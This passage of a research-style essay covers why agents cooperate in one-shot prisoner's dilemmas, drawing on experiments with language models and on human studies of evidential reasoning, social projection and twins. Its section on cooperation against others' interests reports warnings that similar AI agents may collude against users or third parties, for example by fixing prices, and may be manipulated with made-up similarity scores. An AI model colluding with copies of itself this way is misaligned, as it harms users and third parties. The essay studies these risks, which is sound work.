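Kundu and colleagues also had models estimate similarity. They showed each model another model's answers to a set of test questions, along with its reasoning, and asked it to rate how similar the other model was to itself. They did not show the model its own answers or tell it that the rating would be used in a game. For comparison, they calculated how often the two models had agreed. They then gave the scores to five models that played the prisoner's dilemma against one another.

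| Test behind the score | Average payoff with measured agreement | Average payoff with the models' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral judgement | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Expert knowledge | 1.02 | 1.62 |

With the standard payoffs, the average payoff is 1 plus the proportion of cooperative moves, so an average of 1.73 means that the models cooperated 73% of the time. The highest average in any version of the experiment was 1.80, which is what the five models would get if GPT 5.4 mini always defected and the other four always cooperated.

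On the expert questions, the models agreed so rarely that they almost always defected when given the measured score. When they rated each other instead, they gave overly high scores and cooperated 62% of the time. The ratings depended more on the judge than on the model being judged. Judges gave lower ratings when they saw only the other model's answers and not its reasoning.

We might expect this from models with generic self-models. A judge that can't see its own answers may compare the other model with a typical AI assistant instead of with itself. Most AI assistants explain themselves similarly, so most will look familiar. The ratings raised the models' payoffs on the expert questions, but a shared style of explanation is weak evidence that another player will cooperate only if the judge does.

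### Learning about similarity from earlier play

Agents can also infer similarity from records of earlier play instead of receiving a score. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that include language models. They found that agents with optimal planning consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas, where standard game theory predicts mutual defection.

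They explain this with their theory of embedded Bayesian agents. According to Kundu and colleagues, some of the records showed the two agents' earlier games with each other, and others showed how each had played separately against the same computer-controlled characters.

The separate games are especially useful for testing the explanation because each agent has only seen how the other treats third parties, so the two have no history with each other. Agents that have already played each other may cooperate for fear of retaliation. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), a study by several of the same researchers, traced cooperation between trained agents in a repeated dilemma to this sort of mutual pressure.

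The agents can learn more from the separate games when their choices are unusual. Suppose an agent starts with a 10% probability that the other player shares its policy. If half of unrelated players would make the same choice as the agent in each game, four matches raise that probability to 64%, enough for cooperation with the standard payoffs. If nine in ten would, it takes 21 matches to get above 50%. Language models often behave alike, so an agent could easily see a long run of matches and overestimate how strongly they indicate a shared policy.

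The agents in these experiments were not told what percentage alike they were, so they had less of a hint than the models that received similarity scores. But their cooperation after seeing a record does not by itself show which part of the record led them to cooperate. The theory would have stronger support if the agents stopped cooperating when given records that were equally friendly but showed less similarity.

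### Shared identity and shared reasoning

A model might also cooperate just because the other player has its name. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models play a repeated public goods game against three other instances of themselves. The prompt named the other players' model in some games but not in others. Kundu and colleagues report that telling the models the other players were the same model changed how much they contributed. This could be reasoning about a copy or something like loyalty to one's own group, which is common in human writing.

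In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) separated these explanations by varying whether the other player was the same model and whether it would reach the same conclusion. Across seven models and more than 200,000 decisions, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with another instance of themselves when the other player's choices were correlated with their own. Cooperation depended on the expected connection between the choices rather than on shared identity.

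EDT would predict this result. It also counts against loyalty as the main explanation, since a loyal model should have treated its own kind better than an equally correlated stranger. It doesn't fully rule out obedience, because telling a model that the other player will reach the same conclusion may suggest that the model should cooperate.

Za and colleagues also found that telling models to be rational made some cooperate more and others defect more. This may be because "rational" is ambiguous in this game. A model would defect more if it associates rationality with dominance arguments, and cooperate more if it associates rationality with the best outcome for players who reason alike.

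Shared identity does seem to matter in other settings. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether five models showed consideration for other models, for example by supporting an AI assistant that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models from their own family. Cassel and colleagues caution that such behaviour may look like concern for another's welfare without being caused by it.

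Even slight concern for the other player, combined with similarity, can lead a model to cooperate. Suppose a model values each of the other player's points at a fraction w of its own, and the choice correlation Δ is 0.4. Cooperating lowers its own expected payoff by 0.2 and raises the other player's by 1.6. It should then cooperate if w is above 1/8, although it would defect if it cared only about its own points. When a model cooperates with another member of its family, similarity and concern for the other player may each contribute a little.

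### Leanings towards EDT and CDT

Given the same similarity score, some models cooperate and others defect. One reason may be that they lean towards different decision theories. Oesterheld and others published a set of questions in 2025 to measure these leanings, and Kundu and colleagues used it as one of their tests. Some questions check whether a model understands the theories and can work out what each recommends. Others ask for the model's own view, including whether to cooperate with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma.

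According to Kundu and colleagues, this work was the first to establish that more capable models tend to favour EDT. They also quote Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to EDT. If the trend continues, future models will be more likely to cooperate with copies of themselves, no matter how inaccurately they predict their own behaviour.

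The trend doesn't show that EDT is correct. More capable models may recognise that the argument for cooperating with a copy is strong, or they may have absorbed more of the writing in which people make it. Questionnaire answers are also statements about what one should do, and Blandfort and Pawar found that such statements can be a poor guide to behaviour. Choices in games with different payoffs are better evidence of how a model decides.

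### Cooperation against other people's interests

Cooperation between copies can harm others. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers cooperate by both charging the highest price, so their customers pay more. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against their users or third parties, and that agents that think alike may all fail at the same time, for instance in financial markets. They also warn that someone could manipulate an agent with a made-up similarity score.

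Cassel and colleagues also worry that models which care about one another may be more willing to cooperate in pursuing harmful goals. They cite a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that such cooperation is a real risk, though it is unclear whether concern for other models played any part.

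## Whether people treat others as copies of themselves

Two strangers in a one-shot dilemma know almost nothing about each other, but each can consult their own inclinations. A person who treats the stranger as a copy, even a poor one, should expect the stranger to make the same choice, and should take this into account when choosing. There is good evidence that people expect others to choose as they do. It is harder to show that they take this into account, because people who cooperate for other reasons often behave in the same way.

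### How often people cooperate in a single game

In David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of experiments from 1958 to 1992, people cooperated a little under half the time on average, although some of the games had many rounds or let the players talk. Rates in games played only once are similar. *Evidential Equilibria* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2015) cites one study in which 37% of students and 56% of prison inmates cooperated. In another, about 50% cooperated when the moves had neutral labels such as C and D, and up to 60% did when the game had a friendlier name, such as "cooperative game".

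These are rates for individual players. If half of all players cooperate and pairs form at random, both players cooperate in only 25% of games and one exploits the other in 50%, whereas exact copies would always make the same choice.

Cooperation rates also depend on the payoffs. In a 2018 meta-study, Friederike Mengel found that measures of the risk of cooperating and the temptation to defect help explain why cooperation varies so much between experiments.

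Misunderstanding the game can't fully explain why people cooperate, though it might be why some do. *Women are slightly more cooperative than men* (2018) pooled 10,951 observations from 31 studies of one-shot dilemmas played online. Every participant had passed four comprehension questions, including one about which choice would earn them the most.

Kindness explains some of the cooperation. *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014) found that people who cooperated more also tended to give more in a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another. The recipient has no choice to make, so the giver can't be reasoning about what the recipient will choose.

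### Cooperation when the other's move is unknown

An experimenter can separate reasoning about the other player from kindness by telling people what the other player has done. Shafir and Tversky (1992) reported such an experiment in *Thinking through uncertainty*. According to Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, participants played a series of one-shot games, each supposedly against a different student. They played each game under three conditions: they learned that the other player had defected, learned that the other had cooperated, or learned nothing about the other's choice.

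*Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026) repeated the comparison with 72 students, who each played 50 rounds under each condition. They believed they were playing other people on the network, but their opponents did not exist. The table gives the percentage of games in which the students cooperated.

| What the participant knew | 1992 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
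| The other player had defected | 3% | 19.9% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% | 30.1% |
| Nothing about the other's move | 37% | 35.9% |

In both experiments, people cooperated most when they didn't know what the other player had done. This is called the disjunction effect. It seems to conflict with Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which someone who prefers an option if an event happens, and also prefers it if the event doesn't happen, should prefer it when they don't know whether the event happens.

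The 1992 figures imply that many individual choices followed this pattern. Participants cooperated in 37% of games when they didn't know the other player's move. When they did know it, they cooperated in 16% of the same games in one condition and 3% in the other, so they cooperated in at least one of these two conditions in at most 19% of games. So in at least 18% of games, a participant cooperated when the other's move was unknown but defected whichever move they learned of.

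An EDT player might do the same. Once they know the other player's move, their own choice is no longer evidence about it, so they should defect, much as in Oesterheld's example of the postal worker.

If people cooperated to repay kindness, they should have been more willing to cooperate after learning that the other player had done so, but in 1992 the rate fell from 37% to 16%. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami use this fall to argue against several other theories, including one in which people cooperate because they dislike earning more than others. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 8, defecting on a cooperator pays 10 and leaves the cooperator with 0, and a player counts 30% of any lead as a loss. If that player knows the other has cooperated, cooperating is worth 8 and defecting is worth 10 − 3 = 7. The player would therefore cooperate, so learning that the other player had cooperated should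 have raised the rate.

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami make the same argument against two other theories, one in which players do what is best for the pair and one in which some players enjoy cooperating but not enough to cooperate with a defector. Both theories can explain why people defect more after learning that the other player defected, but neither predicts that people will also defect more after learning that the other player cooperated.

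### Other explanations of the disjunction effect

Shafir and Tversky thought that people who are uncertain often fail to think through each possibility. A participant who doesn't know the other player's move may never work out that defecting gives a better result whichever move it was. Once the participant learns the move, there is only one possibility to consider, and the advantage of defecting becomes obvious. On this account, people cooperate without drawing any conclusion about the other player from their own choice.

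Shafir and Tversky also described quasi-magical thinking, which is closer to evidential reasoning. People who think this way act as if their choice could influence the other person's, although they don't really believe it can. In a version of Newcomb's problem where a computer program made the prediction, 26 of 40 participants took only one box.

The disjunction effect may not require another player. In an earlier experiment by Tversky and Shafir, participants imagined a gamble with an equal chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Most would accept a second gamble whether they had won or lost the first, but most declined it when they didn't yet know the result. Nobody else was choosing, so they couldn't infer another person's choice from their own. This favours the idea that uncertainty stops people from thinking a problem through, but the result may not be reliable. In *Replication*, Ziano,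 Kong and colleagues (2021) closely repeated two of the original problems and reproduced the effect in a decision about buying a holiday but not in the gamble.

Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found the disjunction effect in a prisoner's dilemma by asking participants what they believed the other player would do, instead of telling them the other player's move. This result is hard to explain evidentially, because a person who has only guessed the other's move is still uncertain about it, so their own choice could still be evidence of it. But stating a guess may encourage people to treat the other's move as fixed, as Scott Buresh did after forecasting how many of Hofstadter's friends would cooperate.

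Nasu and Maruyama argue that the effect does not violate the laws of probability, because their model allows uninformed participants to be unsure of the other's move. The usual argument that it does violate them assumes that each participant is certain, some expecting cooperation and the rest defection, which would put their average rate of defection between 84% and 97%. Suppose instead that 10% are certain the other will defect, 10% are certain the other will cooperate, and both groups behave as if they had been told. If the remaining 80%, who are unsure, defect about 56% of the time, the overall rate is the observed 63%.

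This removes the paradox but doesn't explain why unsure people defect less. Nasu and Maruyama proved that their model can fit any three rates between 0 and 1, so its fit to these three is not evidence for it.

The 2026 experiment used response times to look for the cause, with a fitted model in which a person starts with some leaning towards one choice and then accumulates evidence until they decide. On average, participants started with about the same leaning towards cooperation when they didn't know the other's choice as when they knew the other had cooperated. But they then moved towards defection more slowly when they didn't know. The difference between these two conditions therefore seems to come from deliberation and not from an initial feeling of goodwill. Participants may have been less drawn to defection because they expected the other to choose alike, or because they hadn't noticed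 that defection always paid more.

### Acts taken as signs

George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tested a more general form of evidential reasoning in 1984. Participants held an arm in very cold water for as long as they could, then exercised and did it again. Before the second attempt, the researchers told some participants that people with healthy hearts can stand the cold for longer after exercise, and told others the reverse. Most participants' endurance changed in the direction that supposedly indicated a healthy heart, and most denied having tried to change it. They seem to have acted to produce a sign of a healthy heart, although how long they kept an arm in cold water could not make their hearts healthier. Suggestion might also explain this result, because people who expect to endure the cold for longer may find it easier to do so.

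Another of Quattrone and Tversky's experiments is closer to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Participants imagined an election, and were more willing to vote if the result depended on how many of their own party's supporters turned out than if it depended on voters with no party. One vote had the same negligible effect in both cases, but in the first, participants could take their own decision as a sign of what other supporters would do.

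Quattrone and Tversky also discussed the Calvinist doctrine that God has already chosen whom to save. Good works cannot change this choice, but a believer may take them as a sign of being saved. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami turn this into a game with the standard payoffs, where God's choice replaces the other player's. The believer gets 3 for being saved without doing good works, 2 for being saved and doing them, 1 for neither, and 0 for doing good works without being saved. If the believer does good works with probability q and thinks the chance of being saved is also q, the expected payoff is 1 + q, so the believer should always do good works.

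Al-Nowaihi and Dhami consider this reasoning a useful shortcut but not a valid inference, because good works are a burden whether or not God has saved the believer. A follower of EDT would reject that objection for the same reason they reject the dominance argument in the twin prisoner's dilemma. The experiments show only that some people reason this way.

### Expecting others to choose alike

Psychologists use the term "social projection" for the habit of predicting others' behavior from one's own. Joachim Krueger argues that people use their own choices to predict what others will choose, and then pick the strategy that is best for themselves. According to Krueger's review of the evidence, which al-Nowaihi and Dhami cite, cooperators and defectors each think there is a 60% to 70% chance that another player will make the same choice they do.

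These figures give a rough estimate of Δ. Suppose a typical cooperator would have held a typical defector's belief if they had decided to defect. The midpoints of the ranges then give an a of 0.65 and a b of 0.35, so Δ is 0.3. This is too low for cooperation with the standard payoffs, which require a Δ above 1/2. People who project to this extent and care only about their own payoff should cooperate only in games where cooperating requires a smaller sacrifice or produces a larger benefit.

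Projection of about this size can also be reasonable. Someone who considers every rate of cooperation equally likely, as Alice does in the embezzlers example, gets a Δ of 1/3 just by treating their own choice as one more observation.

The figures don't show whether the choice or the expectation comes first. Someone might have an unrelated reason to expect others to cooperate, and then cooperate to return the favour. People may also adjust their expectations afterwards to justify what they did.

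The hawk-dove game helps separate these possibilities. Players get 2 each if both choose dove and nothing if both choose hawk. If they choose differently, the hawk gets 3 and the dove gets 1. Each player therefore does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses. If people formed an expectation first and then made the best reply to it, those who chose dove would expect the other player to choose hawk. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant found instead that the more inclined people were to play dove, the more they expected the other player to play dove. Projection would produce this pattern, but so might a desire to treat a peaceful opponent fairly.

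Projection also appears outside the laboratory. Before the 1980 US presidential election, 87% of Jimmy Carter's supporters expected Carter to win, while 80% of Ronald Reagan's supporters expected Reagan to win. Wishful thinking could explain much of the difference between the two groups. But strong public evidence can override projection. In 1984, only 29% of Walter Mondale's supporters expected him to win.

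Krueger and Melissa Acevedo found that people reasoned evidentially when dealing with other people but not when dealing with something non-human. This suggests that people treat their own choice as evidence of what another player will do only if they consider that player similar enough to themselves.

### Fischer's similarity threshold

The psychologist Ilan Fischer has a theory of how similar the other player has to be. It is called subjective expected relative similarity. Let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. A player estimates the probability pₛ that the other will make the same choice. Cooperating is then worth R × pₛ + S × (1 − pₛ), and defecting is worth P × pₛ + T × (1 − pₛ). The player should cooperate if pₛ is above this threshold:

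pₛ* = (T − S) / (T − S + R − P)

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 3/4. This is the same as the earlier condition for a player whose opponent matches their choice with a fixed probability. In any prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is between 1/2 and 1.

Fischer and a colleague tested the theory on 504 students. The students sat in pairs and guessed whether each of twelve sequences of symbols recorded basketball shots or coin tosses. They could see each other's last six guesses. Each pair then separated and played a single game for money. After choosing but before learning the result, each student marked on a line how closely the other's thinking resembled their own.

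In the prisoner's dilemma, 73.6% of students cooperated when the threshold was 0.61, and 43.5% when it was 0.83. Students whose ratings were in the upper half of the similarity scale cooperated 64.5% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the rest. Results were similar in two other games, chicken and the battle of the sexes.

Fischer predicted the direction of both results, but other theories also predict the first. The highest payoff was always 20 and the lowest was always 1, so the payoff for mutual cooperation was about 12 higher than for mutual defection when the threshold was 0.61, but only about 4 higher when it was 0.83. Anyone who cares about the benefits of mutual cooperation therefore has more reason to cooperate in the game with the lower threshold, whether or not they think about similarity.

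The second result is a correlation, since the experimenters didn't control how similar the students felt. Students who had just cooperated may have rated the other student as more similar because they hoped the other had cooperated too. But the ratings were not pure rationalisation, because students whose guesses had matched more often also tended to rate each other as more similar (a correlation of 0.37).

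The experiment also didn't test the exact threshold, because a mark on an unnumbered line is not a probability. If the marks were read as probabilities, they would average 0.60, and many of the students who cooperated in the game with a threshold of 0.83 would have been well below it. The 2026 experiment on the disjunction effect has the same problem. Its average payoffs imply a threshold of about 0.80, and Krueger's figures suggest that people usually expect a match only 60% to 70% of the time, yet more than a third of choices were cooperative when the other player's move was unknown.

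A stricter test would check whether the effect of similarity depends on the payoffs. *The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas* (2015) notes that Fischer's theory predicts this. For example, raising a player's estimate of pₛ from 0.65 to 0.80 should make them cooperate if the payoffs put the threshold at 0.75, but make no difference if the threshold is 0.60 or 0.90. If people cooperate with similar players simply because they like them, there is no reason to expect the effect to be concentrated around the threshold.

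Fischer's theory also predicts that mutual defection in repeated games can lead to cooperation, because it shows the players that they are alike. In experiments from the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah found that pairs increasingly made the same move, mostly by both defecting, until mutual defection began to give way to mutual cooperation. The embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe can also move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. However, people may also start cooperating because they are tired of punishing each other.

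### Identical and fraternal twins

Identical twins are the closest thing to human copies. They have almost the same genes and usually grow up together, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If similarity leads to cooperation, identical twins should cooperate with each other more than fraternal twins do.

Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs of twins, aged 10 to 82, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Identical twins cooperated more often and were more likely to keep cooperating.

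Identical twins also tend to be closer to each other than fraternal twins are, which could produce the same result. Suppose each twin values the other's points at a fraction w of their own. With the standard payoffs, a twin who cooperates loses 1 point and the other gains 2, so cooperating is worthwhile if w is above 1/2, even if the two choices are unconnected. If w equals the twins' genetic relatedness, it is 1 for identical twins and 1/2 for fraternal twins, so identical twins should cooperate and fraternal twins should be indifferent. Segal and Hershberger based their hypothesis on this kind of evolutionary argument, not on reasoning about copies.

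The researchers also looked at whether similar IQs or social closeness might explain the association. Twins with similar IQs may reason about the game in similar ways, while close twins may care more about each other. These explanations are hard to separate because identical twins tend to be both closer and more similar in IQ than fraternal twins. In repeated games, twins may also cooperate to avoid retaliation.

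Coordination tasks avoid some of these problems because both twins want the same thing, and affection alone doesn't tell a child which answer the other will give. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* compared 53 identical pairs and 85 fraternal pairs with 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age. The children, aged 7 to 13, answered questions for themselves and also tried to match their sibling's answers without discussing them. *Meeting of minds* (McGuire, Marelich and colleagues, 2014) extended this work to adolescents and adults. It reports that the earlier research pointed to shared behavioural tendencies as one reason why identical twins coordinate. But twins who know each other well can also match by remembering each other's tastes.

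Shafir and Tversky's method could help to separate affection from evidential reasoning. If a woman learns that her twin has already cooperated, affection still gives her a reason to cooperate, but her own choice is no longer evidence of her twin's choice. If identical twins cooperated much less after learning this than when they didn't know what their twin had chosen, affection alone would not explain their behaviour.

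### Evidential equilibrium

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami combine these ideas in a formal theory of how people play. Each player has a social projection function, which maps each strategy the player might choose to beliefs about the others' strategies. If the function is constant, the player treats the others' moves as fixed, as a CDT player does. With the identity function, a player who cooperates with probability p believes the other player also cooperates with probability p.

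In an evidential equilibrium, each player's strategy is best given their own projection function. The players' beliefs about each other don't have to be correct, but if they are, the equilibrium is called consistent. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the projection functions are constant and the beliefs are correct.

The worked example is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 4 and 0. If one player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, the first player's expected payoff is:

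4 + 6q − 4p + 2pq

If q is fixed, the player's expected payoff falls as p rises, so the player defects. With the identity function, q equals p and the payoff is 4 + 2p + 2p², which is highest when p is 1, so the player cooperates. Two players with identity functions both cooperate, and each is right about the other. If only one has an identity function, that player cooperates, wrongly expecting the other to do the same, and gets 0. This outcome is still an evidential equilibrium, but not a consistent one.

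The theory therefore requires only that the players believe they resemble each other, whether or not they do. They don't need to know how the other player forms beliefs, so the theory avoids the regress in which each player predicts a player who is predicting them. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami explain the observed rates by assuming that some people use evidential reasoning and others use causal reasoning.

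Daley and Sadowski (2017) developed a related model of "magical thinking", in which players act as if their expectations about others depend on their own choices.

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami's theory explains why people defect more after learning that the other player has cooperated, but it is so flexible that a mixture of evidential and causal reasoners can fit any rate of cooperation. In another of their examples, two players each demand a share of a cake and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami prove that, with suitable projection functions, any division that gives both players something is a consistent equilibrium, and they accept that the general theory allows too many outcomes. They suggest using the identity function when the players are in the same position, which makes the predictions more definite. But this function implies that people who are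 sure to cooperate are also sure that the other player will, which doesn't fit Krueger's figures.

### Whether the prediction affects the choice

People seem to use themselves as a rough model of others. They need very little information to do this, and Krueger's review found that they keep doing it when distracted or short of time. Avoiding it seems to take effort. But this projection gives a self-interested person a reason to cooperate only if their forecast of the other person's choice changes with the choice they are considering, and Buresh's forecast did not change in this way.

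The disjunction effect gives a rough idea of how much cooperation might depend on people treating their own choice as evidence of the other player's. People who cooperate even when they know the other player has cooperated must have another reason, because they have nothing left to infer. In the 1992 experiment, learning that the other player had cooperated lowered cooperation by 21 percentage points, more than half of the original rate. In the 2026 experiment, it lowered cooperation by about 6 points, roughly a sixth of the original rate. Some of the drop may come from people who hadn't thought the problem through until they knew the other player's move. Evidential reasoning may therefore account for some human cooperation, but the 2026 result suggests that its share could be small.

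Researchers could test this more directly by asking each person two questions before they choose: how likely is the other person to cooperate if you cooperate, and how likely if you defect? The difference between the two answers is that person's own estimate of Δ. Krueger's figures can't provide this estimate because one forecast comes from people who had cooperated and the other from people who had defected.

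## Whether human cooperation shows that approximate models are enough

The usual reply to the argument against cooperation appeals to people:

1. People have only rough models of themselves and one another.
2. People sometimes cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.
3. Therefore having only a rough model does not prevent cooperation.

Both premises are true, and they imply that cooperation as such does not require an exact model of the other player. The human example isn't needed to show this, since a program that always cooperates has no model of anyone and still cooperates with its copy.

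People who doubt that copies can cooperate are usually thinking of an agent that cares only about its own payoff, can't talk to the other player and will never meet it again. Humans are a good counterexample only if they cooperate under these conditions too, and do so because of their approximate models.

### Kindness, correlation and reciprocity

In a truly one-shot game, a player might cooperate out of kindness. They might also cooperate because the two players reason alike, so their decisions are correlated. Or they might cooperate out of reciprocity, because the other player may have predicted their choice and may cooperate only with people they expect to cooperate.

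A player who cooperates out of kindness needs no model of how the other player thinks. One who relies on the two players' choices being correlated needs to know that the other player reasons the same way, but not what the other player will do. Reciprocity does require a forecast, but the other player has to make it.

Let K be the value a player places on each of the other's points, as a fraction of one of their own. Let C be the part of the choice correlation Δ that comes from similar reasoning, and R the part that comes from the other player's prediction. With the standard payoffs, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. A player who follows EDT should therefore cooperate, approximately, if:

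K + C + R > 1/2

Suppose C is 0.3, which is roughly what Krueger's figures on projection suggest. That alone is too low to justify cooperating, but if K is 0.1 and R is 0.15, the three add up to 0.55 and the player should cooperate.

The sum slightly overstates the case for cooperating, because it ignores the payoff that the other player gives up by cooperating in return. In the full calculation, Δ is 0.45, so cooperating lowers the player's own expected payoff by 0.1 and raises the other's by 1.55. The player values the other's gain at 0.155, for a net gain of 0.055. If any one of the three reasons were missing, the player should defect.

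A rough model can therefore contribute to a person's decision to cooperate without being enough to produce it. An experimenter who sees only the decision can't tell how much each reason contributed. Correlation and reciprocity also aren't clearly distinct, because someone who treats a stranger by rules of thumb learned from earlier strangers is, in a sense, predicting that this one will be like the others.

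Crude predictions could arguably be enough for some players to benefit from reciprocity, even though it seems to require good ones. Suppose other players can tell only that someone belongs to a group of 1,000 people who tend to overthink things. They correctly forecast how often the group cooperates, and they cooperate with its members equally often. Now suppose that if one member decides to cooperate, we can expect ten members, including that one, to cooperate who otherwise would not. The forecast rises by 1 percentage point, so across 1,000 games the members receive ten more acts of cooperation. The group gains 20 points from these and loses 10 by cooperating more itself.

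A selfish member who cooperates gives up 1 and gets back only 0.02. But a member who cares equally about everyone in the group should cooperate, however weakly the members' decisions are connected. The argument depends on the forecasts being right on average. It also gives people who care mostly about themselves little reason to cooperate.

### Repetition, reputation and norms

In everyday life, people often interact with each other repeatedly, and a strategy as simple as tit for tat can then sustain cooperation without a model of anyone. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) compared theories of this kind of cooperation with experiments on people. The theories were good at describing when people cooperate, but less good at predicting which strategies people use in games with no fixed end.

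Reputation gives people a similar reason to cooperate when others are watching. Norms can work even when nobody is watching, because a person who has learned that decent people cooperate may do so without considering what the other player will do. People can cooperate for any of these reasons without having a model of themselves.

These influences may persist in anonymous games. Perhaps people evolved in small groups where they usually met the same people again, or perhaps they apply their own society's norms wherever they are. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) describes a related suggestion by David Rand and colleagues that people learn strategies that succeed in everyday life and use them by default in the laboratory. In support of this, people who had to decide quickly cooperated more on average than people who had to wait.

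Participants may also doubt that a game is one-shot. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) points out that an experimenter's promise of anonymity is only one of the cues people use. It cites research in which pictures of eyes made people more cooperative, although nobody was watching. Two students at the same university who have just had a long conversation have a better reason than that to think their choices might affect them later.

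### Predicting a stranger's choice

If rough models of other people produce cooperation, those models should be somewhat accurate. Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in 1993. In their experiment, 99 participants talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma for money. Each participant predicted what the other two would do. The predictions were better than chance, even though anyone planning to defect had a reason to seem cooperative.

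Sparks and colleagues ran three more studies of this kind. Participants' predictions were no better than chance in the first study but were better than chance in the other two. In these and the three earlier studies combined, the odds that a participant would predict cooperation were about 2.2 times as high for a partner who cooperated as for one who defected. The researchers describe this accuracy as "better than chance, but far from perfect". Participants also predicted cooperation too often.

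This accuracy would give a self-interested player only a weak reason to cooperate. At best, with odds 2.2 times as high, people predict cooperation from about 60% of cooperators and 40% of defectors. If the other player always acted on such predictions, R would be about 0.2. For reciprocity alone to justify cooperation with the standard payoffs, the odds would have to be more than nine times as high. This would be true, for example, if people predicted cooperation from slightly over 75% of cooperators and slightly under 25% of defectors.

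Even 0.2 may be too high, because the studies compare different people. If someone makes an honest impression and then decides to defect, that decision doesn't change the impression they already made.

People may also cooperate without being able to predict each other. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), groups of three strangers talked for ten minutes before learning that they would play a prisoner's dilemma for money. They also earned a dollar for each correct prediction of another player's choice. Their predictions were no better than chance, but 66% of their choices were cooperative. They were more likely to cooperate if they had grown up in a wealthier area, and with partners whom others rated as more attractive.

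Impressions of a partner can even be misleading. In *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, people more often rejected partners who intended to cooperate than partners who intended to defect.

The best evidence that rough models do produce cooperation comes from He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*. They used a one-shot game with four times the standard payoffs and varied what happened before the players chose:

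| Before choosing | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| The players did not meet | 21% |
| They met in silence for 10 seconds | Slightly above 21% |
| They talked for two minutes but could not make promises | 43% |
| They talked freely for two minutes | 77% |

In the third condition, players could not say anything that their later choice could make a lie. In the fourth, most players promised to cooperate, and most of those who promised did so. He et al. estimate that 74% of the rise in cooperation from 21% to 77% came from players recognising whether their partner was cooperative, and they attribute the rest to reluctance to break a promise. This split is uncertain because a promise both commits the speaker and informs the listener, so the researchers also had to rely on what players said they expected.

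A rough model of another person, formed in two minutes, therefore seems able to make people more cooperative. But it does so mainly for people who would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit them. These people care about more than the money, so they are not really playing a prisoner's dilemma. A player who cared only about the standard payoffs would defect whatever they expected the other player to do, as Scott Buresh did.

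### Players who expect others to see through them

Even a self-interested player can have a reason to cooperate if its choice might change the other player's forecast of what it will do. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) gives the example of two companies deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a much larger amount p. Each company decides in private, but believes that if it decides to sue, there is a probability ε that the decision will leak and the other company will sue as well. If each company expects the other not to sue otherwise, neither should sue when pε is greater than r.

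Halpern and Pass call such players translucent, because their intentions partly show. Each player needs only beliefs about how the other would react if they changed their own plan, whereas players in a program game know each other's full plans.

Capraro and Halpern use this idea to explain cooperation in experiments. Suppose a player intends to cooperate and thinks the other will cooperate with probability β. If the player switches to defection, the other notices with probability α and defects too. When cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, the player expects βb − c from cooperating and (1 − α)βb from defecting. Cooperating is better if:

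αβb > c

With the standard payoffs, the player should cooperate if αβ is above 1/2. This is the same condition as before, because the other player cooperates with probability β if the player cooperates and (1 − α)β if the player defects, and the difference between these, Δ, is αβ. If α is 0.7 and β is 0.8, Δ is 0.56 and the player should cooperate. If β is 0.6 instead, Δ is 0.42 and the player should defect. A CDT player can accept this reasoning, since a visible change of plan would cause the other player to defect.

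Players in an anonymous game played over computers can't see each other's intentions. Capraro and Halpern argue that people carry over the belief that others can see through them from everyday life, where it is more appropriate. They cite experiments by Gilovich and others in which liars overestimated how easily people could detect their lies.

The prediction studies suggest that people would have to greatly overestimate this effect to cooperate. A player needs α to be above 1/2 even if they are certain that the other player will otherwise cooperate, but the real effect estimated from the studies is about 0.2 at most. If this theory explains why people cooperate, their rough models help them cooperate because the models are wrong, and a more accurate model would lead them to defect.

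The theory correctly predicts that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger or the cost is smaller. But explanations based on kindness or correlation predict this too, so the finding does little to show which explanation is right.

### Simulated agents that cooperate with their own kind

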